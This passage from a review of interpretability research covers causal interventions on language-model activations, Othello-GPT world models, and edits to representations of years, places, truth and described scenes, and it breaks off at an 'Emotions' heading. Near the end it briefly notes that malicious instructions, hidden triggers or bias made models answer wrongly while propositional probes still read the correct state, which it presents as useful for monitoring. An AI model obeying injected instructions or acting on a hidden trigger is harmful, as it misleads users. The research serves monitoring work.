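The small drop from 99.1% to 98.8% is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those directions, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't conclusive. Language models can compensate for a missing component, a behavior called *self-repair*. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that some components stay inactive until a researcher disables an earlier one, and then take over from it. GPT-2 Small, for example, has "backup" heads for copying the right name.

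Suppose an attention head adds 6 to the score of the correct name. When a researcher removes it, a backup head that normally does nothing adds 4. The score falls by only 2, so the first head looks much less important than it is. The researcher could measure the first head's direct contribution by removing it while holding all later heads at their values from the unedited run.

An intervention can miss a variable the model uses if the model stores it in more than one place, even if no component reacts to the edit. A model might store Nina Foch's birth year both at the last token of her name and at a later token. If either copy is enough, erasing one has no effect. An interchange at one token can also fail because the other copy still encodes 1924. To see the variable's effect, the researcher then has to edit both copies at once. A null result from one location is therefore weak evidence that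 a model doesn't use a variable, just as a null result from one badly fitted probe is.

In brains, a sudden intervention can instead make an area look more necessary than it is. Otchy and colleagues reported in 2015 that temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted a learned movement, and that silencing an area called Nif in songbirds disrupted their song. Both skills came back on their own after permanent lesions to the same areas. In the birds, silencing Nif had disturbed HVC, a downstream area that controls song. After a lesion, HVC and the song both recovered within days.

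Editing a language model's activations leaves its weights fixed, so later layers cannot adjust to the change. If erasing a variable harms performance, later layers may have relied on the variable, or they may just be processing unfamiliar input badly. Retraining the network after the erasure, the nearest equivalent of recovering from a lesion, would show whether a network can perform the task without the information, not whether the original network used it. Swapping in the variable's value from another input avoids much of the problem, because later layers then receive a familiar kind of value.

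### Edits that miss or spill over

A researcher needs to know whether the edit worked as intended before interpreting any of these results. Canby and colleagues split this question into two measures, using separate probes to check whether an edit changed the grammatical number of "boy" but not that of "keys".

*Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the target. If the edit should turn "boy" into a plural, completeness is the probability that the checking probe gives to "plural" afterwards. If the edit should erase the number, completeness is 1 when the probe gives both options a probability of 0.5, and 0 when it is certain of either. *Selectivity* measures how little the probe's prediction for "keys" changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

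reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

A plain average would give at least 0.5 to an edit that does nothing, since such an edit is perfectly selective. The harmonic mean gives it a low score. These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
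| AlterRep | sets a chosen value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets a chosen value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets a chosen value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | sets a chosen value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The two erasure methods left "keys" mostly alone but did not remove much. A completeness of 0.33 corresponds to the checking probe still giving one option a probability of about 0.83. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves activations to the other side of each classifier's boundary instead of removing the direction, so the large gap between the two methods comes from the kind of edit and not from the directions. AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on BERT's behaviour. BERT normally chooses the right verb 98.6% of the time, and at most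 settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

These scores may understate how well erasure works. No English sentence has a subject with its number removed, so the checking probes were never trained on such activations and may have responded to them unpredictably. Activations for a plural subject such as "boys" don't have this problem. Canby and colleagues think this lack of training probably explains the low scores, and they consider it a problem with erasing a property by any method. But they didn't test LEACE, and they studied only one task in one model.

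No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to a newer method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The newer method achieved perfect completeness, and it had higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on all but one set of sentences.

### When the map does the computing

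If some variables have a nonlinear form, researchers might search for them with nonlinear maps. They would transform the activation, swap one part of the result, and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the task the network solves.

The proof has two main conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation in each layer. The first condition means that an activation identifies the entire input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself, whether or not the network ever computes them. The second condition guarantees that the map can return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm gives after the swap.

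Their experiments found such maps in practice. The task was to name the person who receives something, and the algorithm first works out which of the two names is repeated. A map with eight nonlinear layers matched a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, when the weights were random. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

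Powerful probes have the same problem. Just as Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe could learn random tags for words, a nonlinear map can learn an algorithm. Intervening on the network doesn't solve this, because the map determines what the intervention is.

One response is to test the map on very different inputs. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the nonlinear map did badly, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general rule. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to causal tests. But testing on new inputs can't rule out every false positive, since Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect with new names, objects and sentence patterns.

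Comparing trained and untrained networks also helps. As the Pythia model learned the task, simpler maps were enough to match it to the algorithm, but a linear map came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. In some cases, even a linear map matched the algorithm more often than the model got the right answer.

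Most researchers use only linear maps, to which the general proof does not apply. But a theorem in *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can still join unrelated directions whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another can steer the output. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The case for linear maps also depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear form in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. This is a reason to try linear maps first, but two facts weaken it. Researchers who search mainly with linear maps will mainly find linear variables, and in most of BERT's layers, Canby and colleagues' nonlinear edits were more reliable than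 their linear ones.

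## What do the Othello experiments show?

In the board game Othello, researchers can calculate exactly what the board looks like after any sequence of moves and how a change to the board should change a network's predictions. They have used the game to test all four claims that a successful probe might support: that the activations contain information about a variable, that a linear reader could use that information, that the network does use it, and that the network has a coherent model of the world.

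### The game and the network

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens with E3, for example, the white disc on E4 lies between E3 and E5 and turns black. White can then play D3, F3 or F5.

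Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary consists of the names of the 60 squares on which players can place discs, with no symbols for players, colours or flips. The vectors for the squares start out random, so they carry no information about which squares are neighbours. After the opening above, the network's whole input would be "E3".

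They trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they trained it without the games that open with C5, which are about a quarter of all possible games.

### Reading and editing the board

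For each square, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether it was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones with one hidden layer, and also trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
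| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear probe, so training must have made the board much easier to read. This is good evidence for the first claim, because the nonlinear probe might otherwise have computed the flips itself, as Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe memorised random tags. Because the linear probes did poorly, Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

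To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, the researchers changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this in each of the later layers. For example, if Black opens with E3 and they change E4 from black back to white, White's legal moves should be C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5. No legal game leads to this board, because opening with E3 always flips E4, so the network can't have learned the right answer from examples of the position.

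The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the new board, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. If the top five predictions included only four of the five legal moves, that counted as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the missing legal move. On 1,000 boards that can occur in a game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, or about one wrong move for every 17 boards. On 1,000 boards that can't occur, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

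This is strong evidence for the third claim. The edits put the network into unusual states, so they might have activated a hidden pathway, but that pathway would have had to produce the right set of moves for 2,000 different boards. The experimenters also chose the edits only for their effect on the probe, whereas distributed alignment search chooses edits for their effect on the output.

The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate players trying to win.

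### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

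The two ways of labelling contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but one can't convert between them linearly. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1. A linear probe can only compute *am* + *bt* + *c*, and its score would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

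| Turn | Disc | *m* | *t* | Probe's score | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 | a + b + c | positive |
| White | black | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c | positive |
| Black | white | −1 | 1 | −a + b + c | negative |
| White | white | 1 | −1 | a − b + c | negative |

The first two scores add up to 2*c*, and so do the last two, but the first sum must be positive and the second negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, even though *m* and *t* are each perfectly readable. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

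Representing the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task because one set of rules then works for both players. A move is legal if it traps "yours" between "mine". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

A failed probe may therefore mean that the experimenter chose the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and they think what counts as a natural variable may depend on the observer. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and Newton's law uses squared distance.

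Freedom to redefine the variable also makes false positives more likely, since someone who tries enough variables will eventually find one that a linear probe can read. Interventions help guard against this. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream in every layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. When they removed a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 0.11 and 2.73. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also trained linear probes on the board and reports near-perfect edits along their directions. These results support both the second and third claims, because the directions that a linear probe reads also control the predicted moves.

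The edits work only if they cover enough layers. In an example from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers still have access to information from before the edit, or that the network repairs itself.

Linear probes can read the board from a small network even when the network doesn't use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to predict legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but the network did not use that information to choose moves. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a board that is ready only after the last layer can be used only by the final linear step. A four-layer network behaved like the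 original eight-layer one.

### How much of the board requires flips?

The black/white probe's accuracy of 75% is lower than what Garg achieved without using the network. Garg's baseline uses facts about each square that one can get from the list of moves without working out any flips: whether anyone has played there, which player, and how long ago. In effect, it predicts the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. It is right for 80% of all squares and 64% of the occupied ones.

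Since the moves fully determine the board, the ceiling is exactly 1, and here the headroom (the gap between floor and ceiling) is the part of the board that depends on flips. For the linear black/white probe, the share of the headroom is

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06 / 0.20 = −0.30

For the linear mine/yours probe, whose floor is 0.81, it is

U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.176 / 0.19 ≈ 0.93

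or 0.92 with Garg's unrounded figures. The black/white probe therefore provides no evidence that the network works out flips, while the mine/yours probe recovers almost everything that flips add.

Garg's floor used the best of several decoders, some of them nonlinear. A purely linear floor, which is a closer comparison for a linear probe, still reaches 0.76 for black/white. Garg also gave linear probes the facts about placement together with the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.18 for mine/yours and lowered it by 0.001 for black/white.

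The conclusion about the black/white probe depends on which facts the floor includes. If the floor uses only the square's position and the number of moves so far, it falls to 0.62, and the same probe seems to recover a third of the headroom. Garg's nonlinear black/white probe had an accuracy of 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom above the stricter floor. This probably understates what the network contains, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 98%, which would recover roughly 90% of that headroom.

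The black/white probe scored below the floor on a network whose activations contained nearly the whole board, so a score below the floor doesn't show that the information is missing.

The floor also helps to decide whether the board meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a *learned* world model, which is that no equally simple function can compute it from the input. Whether a square is empty fails this condition, because a linear function can compute it from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, before its MLP. Disc ownership is a better candidate, since a linear function of Garg's facts about placement gets only 80% of squares right.

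### One board for several games

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once to see whether they would learn one board or two. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

| Game | Difference from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip |
| DelFlank | trapped discs disappear, a move need only be next to one's own disc, and the starting position differs |
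| Iago | the rules are the same, but the names of the squares are scrambled |

They trained separate linear probes for each game, then used the probes for ordinary Othello to edit boards in NoMidFlip and DelFlank. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as well as edits made with each game's own probes. This extends the evidence for the third claim to new rules. It also gives some support to the fourth, because the network evidently uses the same board format across games.

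The probes' directions differed, however. Their average cosine similarity to the directions for ordinary Othello was about 0.95 for NoMidFlip but only about 0.67 for DelFlank. If such different directions steer the network about equally well, we can't infer from successful steering exactly which direction the network reads. Chawla and colleagues also pushed the activations in all eight layers at once, and acknowledge that this may be more than necessary.

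Rotating the activation space raised the similarity between the directions for Iago and those for ordinary Othello from 0.03, the same as for random directions, to 0.98. Random directions rotated in the same way reached 0.68. Chawla and colleagues then found a single rotation for the activations themselves. When they applied it partway through a game of ordinary Othello, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, unless they applied it in the last layer. The network's arrangement of the board therefore doesn't depend on the names of the squares.

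Some sequences of moves are legal in two games but lead to different boards in each. For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the network mostly uses one shared representation of the board, with a separate signal for which rules apply. Steering the components that carry this signal changed the network's preference between moves legal in only one of the games. The share of probability on ordinary Othello's moves rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when the components were steered in one direction and fell to 0.01 when they were steered in the other.

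The DelFlank probes, by contrast, were accurate on typical DelFlank games, but their accuracy fell to about 67% on longer sequences that are also legal in ordinary Othello. The probe for ordinary Othello was about 99% accurate on these sequences. Such sequences are very rare in random DelFlank games, so the network correctly treats them as ordinary Othello. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy on them to 77%. So even in a tiny artificial world, a probe's success on typical inputs doesn't guarantee that the network represents the same variable on unusual ones.

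### Seven language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text generally didn't help, and often made the results worse.

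Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't rely on probes. They learned a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, then measured how similar the mapped activations were to the second model's. The average cosine similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs they compared. They also showed examples in which the square with the vector most similar to the predicted move's was next to that move on the board. They considered this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

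This is weaker evidence about the state of the board, because the researchers neither decoded the board nor edited it. Two models that process the same moves could have similar activations for many reasons, such as encoding the latest move or how far the game has progressed. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games, so their activations could be similar even though they hadn't mastered the rules. The result about neighbouring squares suggests that the models learn something about the layout of the grid, but as with maps in word statistics, this could come from which moves tend to occur together. At most, these results support the first claim for the layout, and they do not test whether the models track which discs are where.

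### How the network works out the board

A person would work out the board by starting from the opening position and applying each move in turn. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need about one layer per move. A game can have up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers.

The activations contain information about individual changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues decoded which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed flips and false alarms) of up to 97 out of 100. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" reduced errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network also uses this information. But it could use it without having a general procedure for updating the board.

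jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reports evidence that the network instead computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One could imagine a rule like "if someone has just played A4, B4 is occupied and C4 belongs to the same player, B4 now belongs to that player too". Hundreds of such rules could produce an accurate board without any of them expressing the general rule for flips. The analysis was an interim one, and it does not rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

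These findings don't undermine the evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition concerns how activations relate to the world, and doesn't restrict how the network computes them. The findings do weaken the fourth claim if "coherent model" means that the network has learned the rules in a general form. Local rules might also fail in unusual positions where a general rule would succeed. However, a reply to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that a collection of local rules may be close to the best that this kind of network can do. If so, the local rules reflect how transformers have to work more than a failure to learn the game.

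The network doesn't always need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which a probe could read every square correctly with the first in which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal predictions sometimes appeared in an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end. It also happened when the probe had to be correct only about the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves, so the network may use simpler clues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by discs.

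Editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the board is a causal world model but probably not a causally complete one. They cite Othello as a case where a network combines a world model with brittle heuristics. Researchers have also fine-tuned Othello models on new tasks to test a separate question, whether the board shapes what the network learns next.

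### Why Othello is a favourable case

Othello makes it unusually easy for a network to learn a world model and for researchers to find it. The legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so tracking the board directly improves the network's predictions. The board has 64 squares with three possible values each, and the input contains everything needed to work out its state. Researchers can label millions of positions without error, know that the highest possible probe accuracy is 100%, and can calculate the legal moves even for boards that no game could produce.

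Ordinary text has none of these advantages. A model can often predict the next word without knowing the state of whatever the text describes, and that state has no fixed list of variables. Researchers who fail to find a variable might have chosen the wrong labels, as they did when they labeled Othello discs black and white, but they usually don't have a complete description of the world to help them discover the mistake.

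Even within Othello, results were weaker for a network trained on championship games than for one trained on random games. The championship network's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the nonlinear probe's lowest error was 9.4%, more than five times as high as for the random-game network. The championship data contained less than 1% as many games, and the players chose their moves to win, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the amount of data and how much from the players' strategy.

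## Which claims about models trained on ordinary text have passed a causal test?

The best causal results are for dates. Experimenters have edited activations to change the year a language model gives for a person's birth or a book's publication, and the answer has mostly changed as intended. Editing representations of place, truth, described scenes and emotion also changes what models write, but few experiments check whether the text changes in the way the variable's meaning predicts. This is harder to check than in models trained on Othello games, where the rules determine the legal moves for any edited board. With ordinary text, the experimenter has to find a question whose answer depends on the edited variable and little else.

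### Years and quantities

Karl Popper's birth year was one of many values that Heinzerling and Inui steered. For each of several numeric properties, they collected activations and answers from Llama-2-13B for 1,000 well-known people or places. They then used partial least squares, a regression method, to look for the directions along which activations vary most closely with the answers. They pushed the activations of 100 other people or places along these directions in 80 steps, and based the size of the largest pushes on the range of values in the training data.

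| Property | R² for predicting the model's answer | Rank correlation between push and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | at least 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | at least 0.79 | 0.55 |

Elevation was the hardest of the four to predict and the easiest to steer, so decoding accuracy was a poor guide to control. (Longitude is at a disadvantage, because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific.)

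These correlations measure only the order of the answers, and the amounts were often absurd. Without an edit, the model put the population of the German town of Zittau at 40,000. A small push raised this to 10 million, and stronger ones to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, yet the rank correlation was still 0.98. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed Popper's birth year down along the direction that best predicted birth years, the answer went from 1883 to 1619 and then back up to 1888. The directions seem to represent "later" or "more", but not a calibrated scale. Emneby and colleagues did check the amounts, but could only roughly halve the squared error for birth decades in Llama-2-7B.

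The edits were much more specific in Llama-2-13B than in the 7B model. In the 13B model, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the property they targeted and 0.58 for other properties. Heinzerling and Inui also ran the regression on shuffled labels and random vectors, where it failed as it should, but these controls don't test the steering. The researchers also leave open whether these directions matter for comparisons such as "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?"

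A second study, *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025), is less encouraging about population. It reports that replacing a model's whole internal state for a relation between cities changed its answers consistently, but editing only the direction of a population probe did not.

Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B whose value had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed it at a range of values while the model completed "was written in 19" for one song, one film and one book, using nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison. Adjusting the time neuron could change the predicted decade for all three works, but three are too few to estimate how reliable the effect is.

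### Curved representations

A steering vector assumes that each extra year moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, allows the years to lie along a curve instead:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z)

Here z is the year, each u is a fixed direction, and each f is a function of the year. If there were only one function and it rose steadily with z, the curve would be a straight line. Modell's method finds the functions of the year that a linear probe can predict best, then the direction for each. In Llama-2-7B, the best-predicted function for release dates was close to the year itself, and combinations of the first five roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

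To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell took 1,400 works not used to fit it, added a multiple of φ(z) to the activation at the last token of each title, and measured the probability that the model would then give a release year within two years of z. Edits worked best in layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, perhaps because attention had already copied the date to later tokens. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the model still completed the sentence with a year about as often as before, so the edits did not simply break it. Modell describes the edits as having "some success" in producing the target year.

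The size of the edits is a problem, though. φ(z) estimates the difference between the average activation for works from year z and the overall average, and Modell multiplied it by 100. An edit that large probably pushes the activation well outside its natural range, where the edit could take effect through a hidden pathway. Modell also didn't compare the curve with a straight line, so the experiment can't show that the curvature matters.

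In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, the curve is a loop. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre and far from every day. The halfway point along the circle is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

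When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along the fitted curve from one day to another, the model's probability shifted through the days in order. When they moved it along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. So weak effects from straight-line steering might sometimes mean that the experimenter chose the wrong path.

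The experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues is the clearest case in which editing a representation of time produced the whole expected sequence of answers. But they took the activations from layer 28 of 32 and grouped them by the correct answer. At that depth, the activations may mostly encode the word the model is about to write. The experiment therefore shows that the answers form a loop in the model's activations, and leaves open whether the model works out an answer by moving around that loop.

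Other results on time are harder to interpret. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) found that, of the variables it tested, time of day responded least to intervention, even when the edit disturbed the full latent space. If disturbing the whole space has little effect, we can't learn anything about a time direction from a failed edit along it. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-14B towards earlier historical periods, and the model began to write "thou" and "hath". A model could change its style in this way without placing any event in time.

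### Places

No one seems to have published an experiment in which they edited a place's coordinates inside a language model and then asked it about distance or direction. When Heinzerling and Inui edited longitude, they asked the model only for the longitude. The other tests are about countries, climates and the word "near".

Gurnee and Tegmark set two "space" neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions got worse. Without one of them, the probability the model gave to "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe fell to about a seventh of its original value (a rise in loss of 1.97). Removing the other neuron mainly hurt predictions of climate codes and temperatures. A neuron for continents and another for climate zones would explain these results as well as neurons for coordinates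 would. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten most affected passages for each neuron, so we can't tell how specific the effects were.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closest to testing whether a place's coordinates affect other answers. They trained a probe for latitude and longitude on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, then gave the model prompts that named a city and ended "is located in the country of". They changed the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name in 80 small steps, to move the probe's prediction either towards the city's true location or away from it.

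| Edit | Change in accuracy | Average change in the right country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.2 percentage points | +0.01 |
| Away from the true location | about −50 percentage points, to nearly zero | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first edit had so little effect because the model was already performing near its limit. The second result is less informative than its size suggests. Moving away from the right answer has no natural stopping point, so 80 steps could take the activation anywhere, and a damaged activation would also lower accuracy. There would be better evidence that the model uses the encoded location if it named a country at the *new* location.

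Chen and colleagues changed GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo until the probe placed the city at Buenos Aires. They then measured the effect with a separate classifier they had trained on the model's last layer, so the result was not GPT-Neo's own answer. The classifier's scores for South American countries rose and those for Asian countries fell, as one would predict from a map, but not enough to change its answer. As a useful control, random edits in the same setting had no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

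*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that true answers are the wrong standard for this experiment, because a model that uses a mistaken map should give mistaken answers. The paper also points out that Chen and colleagues tried edits relative only to the real layout of the world, so they did not compare it with any other arrangement of the cities.

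In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B handles distances stated in words. They copied activations from sentences that placed a British town "near" a city into sentences that gave a distance, such as two hundred miles. This made the model's predictions more like those for "near", especially when the stated distance was long. They call these results preliminary. The experiment shows that the model responds to stated distances, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the town's actual location.

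A simple, direct test would be to set the latitude in Oslo's activation to Nairobi's and ask the model whether Oslo is north or south of Rome. If the model uses a latitude scale, the answer should change from north to south, and an equally large edit along the longitude direction should not change it. If the model relies on associations with Norway, the answer may stay the same, or change only once the model also places Oslo in Kenya.

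### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark intervened on Llama-2 as well as probing it. They asked the model to label statements as true or false, and changed its activations at the end of each statement. Adding their truth direction made the model treat false statements as true, and subtracting it made the model treat true statements as false. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements had more effect than the direction of a trained classifier, which agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker later found for steering in general.

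This is good evidence that the direction influences the label, but weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because a change in what the model represents as true should also change its other outputs. For example, a model that represented "Paris is in Japan" as true should also output that visitors to Paris need yen.

Results on later models are mixed. Removing a truth probe's direction from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations changed some of its answers, but small shifts along another probe's direction had no consistent effect on two other models. Barenholtz also cites two studies in which truth probes failed to generalise in basic ways.

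Context can reverse the effect of pushing a model's activations along a direction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a "behavioral factuality" direction that, in simple contexts, biases a model towards answering yes to every question. Pushing along it with no conversation and after a full one had similar effects on questions about consciousness, but opposite effects on questions about chakras. Either the direction represented something else by the end of the conversation, or later layers were using it differently. In both cases, a test on short statements would not have predicted the edit's effect.

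### Described scenes

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Li, Nye and Andreas, is the closest equivalent to the Othello experiments for the state of a situation. They took BART and T5, which had already learned from ordinary text, and trained them further on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. They then combined activations from two texts, each of which described emptying a different beaker. The model tended to continue with instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty, although neither text described that state. The edit therefore had the effect expected if the activations represent which beakers are empty, but only in a small artificial world on which the models had received extra training.

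In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to find directions for six spatial relations in Llama-3.2-3B, with no extra training. They then asked the model where the object was and added one of the directions at the last token before it answered.

| Direction added | Answers that named it |
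|---|---|
| Above, below, left | 100% each |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

Overall, 74.3% of the edits succeeded. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that wouldn't explain why "behind" failed. They conclude that the model uses a spatial representation. However, the same scores would result if each direction only made one word more likely, because the edit came right before the answer and an answer counted as correct if it contained that word. Probe accuracy can't distinguish these explanations either, since the sentence itself contains the relation. To test whether the edit changes a represented scene or only the likelihood of a word, one could edit the cup's position at an earlier token and ask what is underneath the cup.

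*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested harder spatial tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its probes had an R² of at most 0.40, much lower than for Tehenan and colleagues' simple sentences. Even so, copying activations in the middle layers reliably moved the model's answers towards a different path through the described space. The features for relations, orientation and coordinates had little in common, so the model doesn't appear to use one spatial representation for all three.

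A model can also represent a scene correctly and still answer incorrectly. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built "propositional probes", which read off who has which property. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a probe should recover that Greg is the nurse and Laura is the physicist. The probes worked on short stories and Spanish translations after training on simple English sentences. They also stayed accurate when a malicious instruction, a hidden trigger or gender bias led the model to give a wrong answer. The probes are attractive for monitoring because they could decode the correct state even when something else determined the output.

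### Emotions

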